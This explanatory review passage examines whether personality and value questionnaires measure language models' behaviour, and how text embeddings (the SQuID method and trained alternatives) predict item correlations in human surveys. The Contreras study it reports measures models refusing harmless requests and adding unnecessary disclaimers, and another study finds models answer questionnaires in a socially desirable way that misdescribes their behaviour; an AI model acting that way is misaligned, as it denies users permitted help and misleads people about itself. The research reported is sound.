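Some researchers defend the inventories by changing a model's instructions and checking whether its scores change to match. *MindShift* (2025) gave large chat models the MMPI, a long clinical personality inventory. Strong prompts to increase a trait moved the scores in the expected direction in 98 to 100 per cent of cases, and the inventory's built-in consistency check identified models whose answers were unreliable. *MindShift* concludes that the MMPI is a valid tool for language models. *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?* cites Serapio-García and colleagues, who prompted models to show specific levels of the Big Five traits and recovered those levels with a questionnaire.

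These results show that instructions change the scores, but not whether they change a model's other outputs in the same way, or whether its score without such instructions means anything.

In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025), Song, Choi and colleagues compared eight open chat models' questionnaire scores with their likely replies to everyday queries. They used 104 real queries, each with five possible replies, and calculated how likely each model was to give each reply. Earlier ratings by 681 people had linked the replies to particular values and traits. If a model scores higher on benevolence than on power, it should also favour replies that express benevolence.

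The models' questionnaire scores matched their replies poorly. A long and a short values questionnaire ranked a model's values similarly, with an average correlation of .74, but the long questionnaire and the replies correlated at only .31. For the Big Five, the correlations were .77 and .26. Human participants' questionnaire scores did predict which replies they identified with, so the replies themselves did not explain the poor match. When the researchers told the models to play people of different ages, genders, education levels or political views, the questionnaire scores generally changed in the direction seen in real surveys, but the probabilities of the replies did not.

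The researchers think the models recognise what an item is about and respond in a socially desirable way. They rewrote the Big Five items to make the traits less obvious, replacing "is talkative", for example, with a description of someone who keeps a conversation going when others have nothing left to say. The traits then explained 24 per cent of the variation in the answers, down from 49 per cent. The drop was smaller for the values questionnaire and could have been due to chance. The study used fixed replies, so it did not measure what the models would write freely.

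Contreras did measure free writing in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026). To address the objection that human inventories ask about the wrong things, the study used new items about habits typical of chat models, such as refusing harmless requests and adding unnecessary disclaimers. The answers formed five scales with alphas of at least .93. But when 151 people rated samples of the models' actual replies, their ratings correlated with the questionnaire scores at only .09 on average.

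Noise in the ratings can't explain such a low figure, because the ratings were reliable enough to allow correlations of .55 to .78. Llama 4 Maverick's answers put it slightly below average for caution, but human raters placed it almost two standard deviations above average. Only wordiness showed a moderate correlation (.40), and even that was uncertain because the sample had just 25 models. The scales were highly reliable but had little validity as measures of behaviour.

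The best evidence for questionnaires comes from asking more specific questions. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026), Kocielnik, Han and colleagues point out that the Big Five predict particular behaviours weakly even in humans, with correlations that rarely exceed .20. They asked 11 recent models about their attitudes and intentions for a specific task, such as turning over cards carefully in a risk-taking game, and then gave them the task in the same conversation. Across tasks on risk-taking, honesty and giving in to social pressure, answers and behaviour correlated at .40 on average, about as strongly as in people, while the Big Five predicted almost nothing. When the researchers included a fourth task on implicit bias, the correlations for individual models ranged from .75 for Claude 4.5 Haiku to −.53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

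If a model answers a questionnaire and then does a task in the same conversation, its answers are part of its input and may influence how it does the task. When Kocielnik and colleagues put the two in separate conversations, the answers were no longer linked to whether the model gave in to social pressure, though they were still linked to its implicit bias and honesty. A company that wants to know whether its chatbot will give in to insistent customers would therefore need to test it in conversations of that kind, since its questionnaire answers predict this poorly.

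## The 2025 study that used language models to examine a questionnaire

In September 2025, Pellert, Lechner and Strohmaier, joined by Indira Sen of the University of Mannheim, reversed the roles of the 2024 study and used language models to examine a questionnaire. They wanted to know whether the wording of the items alone could predict which ones people answer similarly. The models did not answer any items.

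They chose the PVQ-RR, which has 57 items, three for each of Schwartz's 19 narrower values. Researchers normally need a large sample of respondents to find out whether such items group together as intended. If they could judge this well from the text alone, they could spot a misplaced item before paying anyone to fill in a survey.

Earlier attempts had mixed results. Yanitski and Westbury (2026), in *semanticfa*, describe a 2014 study in which similarity of wording explained 47 to 79 per cent of the variation in the correlations between items in workplace surveys, but almost none in a Big Five inventory.

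### Why embeddings miss opposites

An embedding is a list of numbers, often several thousand, that a model uses to represent the meaning of a text. Sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. Researchers usually compare two embeddings by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

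In practice, cosines between sentences rarely fall below zero, because sentences share many general features of language that push all the cosines up. Hommel and Arslan (2025), in *Language models accurately infer correlations between psychological items and scales*, give an example from a widely used model. "I am the life of the party" had a cosine of .32 with "I make friends easily" and a slightly higher .35 with "I keep in the background", even though that last item describes the opposite kind of person.

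People's answers to the first and last of these statements correlate negatively. Schwartz's circle relies on negative correlations like this one to place conflicting values, such as conformity and self-direction, on opposite sides. A method that cannot distinguish conflicting values from unrelated ones has no basis for placing values opposite each other.

### Subtracting what the items share

Pellert and his co-authors call their solution SQuID, short for "Survey and Questionnaire Item Embeddings Differentials". They average the embeddings of all 57 items and subtract this average from each one:

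*d*ᵢ = *y*ᵢ − (*y*₁ + *y*₂ + … + *y*₅₇) / 57

Here *y*ᵢ is the embedding of item *i*, and *d*ᵢ is what remains after the subtraction. An invented questionnaire with four items and three numbers per embedding shows the effect. Items A and B conflict, as do C and D, and the 5 represents what all four items have in common.

| Item | Embedding | After subtracting the average (5, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|
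| A | (5, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
| B | (5, −1, 0) | (0, −1, 0) |
| C | (5, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) |
| D | (5, 0, −1) | (0, 0, −1) |

Before the subtraction, the cosine of A and B is 24/26, or .92, and the cosine of the unrelated items A and C is 25/26, or .96. Afterwards the cosines are −1 and 0, so the conflict between A and B is easy to see.

Schwartz recommends scoring people in much the same way, by subtracting each person's average across all items. Pellert and colleagues treat each position in an embedding as a respondent and the number in that position as the respondent's answer, so SQuID applies Schwartz's correction to these artificial respondents.

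### Results for the 19 values

The team tested five embedding models. Linq-Embed-Mistral was then the best open model on a standard benchmark of text similarity, and a Gemini model from Google was the best closed one. Two others were smaller general models, and other psychologists had trained the fifth, mpnet-personality, on personality items. Embedding all the items took less than 20 minutes on a 2018 laptop. The researchers averaged the male and female versions of each item to reduce gender bias. They compared the results with published human data pooled from 49 countries.

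The researchers treated the numbers in an embedding as answers, so they could calculate Cronbach's alpha for each value with the usual formula. They also used multidimensional scaling to draw one map of the 19 values from the embeddings and another from the human data. Such maps have no fixed orientation, so they rotated and mirrored the embedding map to fit the human one as closely as possible. They then calculated a congruence coefficient for each axis, with 1 indicating a perfect match.

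| Source | Mean alpha | Congruence, first axis | Congruence, second axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linq-Embed-Mistral | .77 | .88 | .82 |
| Gemini | .64 | .72 | .78 |
| Jina | .67 | .37 | .78 |
| KaLM | .67 | .61 | .57 |
| mpnet-personality | .57 | .53 | .26 |
| People | .70 | | |
| Random numbers | −.05 | | |

The best model's map was roughly circular. As Schwartz's theory predicts, the three kinds of universalism were close together and roughly opposite the power values. One difference from the human data was that stimulation lay closer to hedonism.

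The 19 values form 171 pairs. For each pair, the researchers compared the correlation in the best model's embeddings with the correlation in people's answers. Across all pairs, the two sets of figures correlated at .74, so the embeddings explained 55 per cent of the variance in the human correlations (.74² = .55).

### Whether the match is "on par with human data"

The paper's title says that embeddings recover the value dimensions "on par with human data". The best model's alpha exceeds the human figure for 15 of the 19 values. But alpha computed from embeddings shows only how similar the items are in meaning, so three near-copies of one sentence would score very high and still make a poor scale.

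The other four models had a lower average alpha than people, and their maps matched the human one less well. Picking the best of five after seeing the results makes a method look somewhat better than it is, but Linq already led the benchmark for open models, which was an independent reason to expect it to do well. Even Linq's congruence of .82 on the second axis is just below .85, the usual minimum for "fair" similarity.

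The .74 is stronger evidence, because nothing in the method forces the embeddings to agree with people about particular pairs of values, but it is well short of a perfect match. Calling it "on par" would require knowing how well the answers from one half of the countries predict those from the other half, which the paper doesn't test. The paper also reports the .74 only for embeddings after the subtraction, so SQuID's contribution is unclear.

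Pellert and colleagues also applied SQuID to three personality inventories. Across the five models, the range of correlations between items grew by an average of 262 per cent for a Big Five inventory from the International Personality Item Pool (IPIP), 207 per cent for the BFI-2 and 148 per cent for the six-dimension HEXACO. They took this as a sign that SQuID also works for questionnaires that measure things other than values.

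But a wider range proves little, because the subtraction guarantees some negative similarities. The differences from an average always add up to zero, so they cannot all point the same way. If they are equally long, the average cosine over all pairs of *n* items is exactly −1/(*n* − 1), which is −1/3 in the four-item example. Even items that don't conflict get negative values. For example, if three unrelated items have the embeddings (5, 1, 0, 0), (5, 0, 1, 0) and (5, 0, 0, 1), every pair has a cosine of .96 before the subtraction and −.50 after it.

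Yanitski and Westbury tested SQuID on a 50-item IPIP inventory of the Big Five, using a newer embedding model and answers from 874,434 people. The subtraction doubled the range of the cosines, from between .39 and .94 to between −.27 and .83. Their agreement with the correlations in people's answers rose only from .46 to .49, a difference that could be due to chance.

In the same test, the SQuID similarities were poorly suited to factor analysis, the usual method for finding the dimensions of a personality inventory. They scored .02 on an index of suitability that runs from 0 to 1, compared with .97 for the software's default method. A likely reason is that after the subtraction any item's embedding can be calculated exactly from the other 49, which distorts the statistics that factor analysis relies on. Multidimensional scaling does not have this problem, so SQuID probably works better for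 Schwartz's circle than for the Big Five.

### Memorisation, reverse-keyed items and the missing 45 per cent

The PVQ-RR is freely available online, so it may have been in the models' training data. Pellert and his co-authors do not consider this a crucial problem. They point out that they gave the models at most the questionnaire's standard instructions and never mentioned the study's aim. The best model is also only moderate in size and does well on many other tasks.

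This reply does not rule out memorisation. If the training text listed the items under the names of their values, a model could have learned to give items listed under the same value similar embeddings, regardless of what the researchers told it later. Yanitski and Westbury acknowledge the same possibility for their own results. New items that have never been online would be a better test.

Reverse-keyed items, which the PVQ-RR does not have, are a harder problem. Pellert and colleagues admit that it is unclear what "reversing" an embedding would mean. Multiplying it by −1 reverses the topic along with the direction. In the four-item example, B would become (−5, 1, 0), with a cosine of −.92 to A, even though a reversed B should resemble A.

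The example also makes SQuID look more effective than real embeddings would, because A and B differ in exactly opposite ways. In Yanitski and Westbury's data, items from the same Big Five dimension with opposite keying had an average similarity of .58 before any subtraction, about the same as items from different dimensions (.57). In people's answers, the oppositely keyed pairs correlated at −.34 and the pairs from different dimensions at .02. The embeddings therefore barely distinguished opposites from unrelated items, and subtracting one average from all of them probably adds little of the missing information. Pellert and his co-authors suggest calculating separate averages for regular and reverse-keyed items but have not tested this.

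They suggest several possible reasons why the embeddings left 45 per cent of the variance unexplained. Embeddings and answers may measure partly different things, people's answers contain error, and the models' training text may be biased. They leave separating these causes to future research. Error in the answers probably contributes, since a few of the human scales are unreliable, such as the humility scale, which has an alpha of only .47.

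Some characteristics also occur together in people without being described in similar words. Yanitski and Westbury cite a study of 145 psychiatric symptoms by Kojima and colleagues, in which insomnia and physical symptoms formed one group in people's answers but not in the embeddings. A better language model might still miss such a link, because the link may come from the body rather than from the meaning of the words.

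Even the 55 per cent that the embeddings explained needs careful interpretation. *What are we really measuring* argues that similar wording can make people's answers group together, whatever the psychology behind them. If so, embeddings and answers may agree partly because both reflect the wording, and their agreement would be better evidence of how psychologists write items than of how people's values are organised.

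### Models trained on people's answers

Hommel and Arslan dealt with the missing negative correlations by training a model further. They first used about 570,000 sentence pairs that people had labelled according to whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. They made the similarity of contradictory pairs negative, so that "The moon is shining" and "it is a sunny day", for example, went from .46 to −.46. They then trained the model on correlations between items in 29 public sources of survey data.

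To test it, they predicted the correlations among 246 items from a wide range of psychological scales before collecting answers from 470 people. They found the exclusion rules they had registered in advance too strict, as these would have left only 136 people, so they used looser rules and kept 387. The choice of rules hardly affected the result. The predictions correlated at .59 with the actual correlations between items, compared with .33 for the same model without the extra training. For correlations between whole scales, the predictions correlated at .84 with the actual values.

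The .84 is the better comparison for SQuID's .74, because both are for scales rather than single items. But the two studies used different questionnaires, so the gap does not show that one method is better. Pellert and colleagues left Hommel and Arslan's model out of their comparison, saying it was not openly shared, although Hommel and Arslan state that it has a free licence.

The extra training did not remove the problem entirely. The model predicted positive correlations for 67 per cent of item pairs, though only 59 per cent were. Its accuracy also varied by subject, from .34 among attitude items to .75 among items about work. Hommel and Arslan compare its precision for scales to that of a small pilot study. The equivalent study would have about 20 participants if the predicted correlation is positive and 80 if it is negative. They advise researchers to follow up the predictions with human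 data.

In *Semantic embeddings reveal and address taxonomic incommensurability in psychological measurement*, Wulff and Mata (2025) trained mpnet-personality on 200,000 pairs of personality items to predict how strongly two items correlate, but not whether the correlation is positive or negative. They didn't need the direction to find which of 459 personality scales measure the same thing under different names. The model's predictions correlated at .96 with the actual values for items it had seen in training and at .64 for new ones, so testing a model on familiar items can greatly overstate its accuracy.

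On Schwartz's values, mpnet-personality did worst of the five models. Its training on personality may not carry over to values, but it was also by far the smallest of the four models whose size is public, so it is unclear which of the two mattered. SQuID needs no human answers and works with any embedding model, but training a model to detect contradictions looks more promising for getting the direction right. In Yanitski and Westbury's test, a model trained this way reached an agreement of .56 with people's answers, compared with .49 for SQuID, though they did not test whether the difference could be due to chance.

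### Politicians' personality in their own words

Lechner has also used language models to measure people's personality from what they say in public. Birkenmaier and Lechner (2025), in *Measuring Politicians’ Public Personality Traits Using Computational Text Analysis*, looked for signs of agency (the drive to get ahead) and communion (the drive to get along) in interviews, Facebook posts and speeches by 46 leading German politicians. They took their definitions from an inventory for assessing politicians that Lechner and others had developed, with items such as "a born leader". Human coders agreed with one another at .70 to .78, where 1 is perfect agreement. On a measure that counts both missed cues and false alarms, the best model, DeepSeek-V3, scored .77 against the human labels and GPT-4o scored .76. DeepSeek-V3 found communion in 19 per cent of sentences from the Left party's politicians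 and about 6 per cent from those of the right-wing AfD. Birkenmaier and Lechner had expected such a difference and count it as evidence of validity, but left-wing politicians also talk more about policies to help disadvantaged people, which could be misclassified as personal compassion. The results describe the personality that politicians show in public, which may be partly strategic. The article appeared in December 2025 and lists Lechner at GESIS, although the embeddings paper had listed him only at Jam three months earlier.
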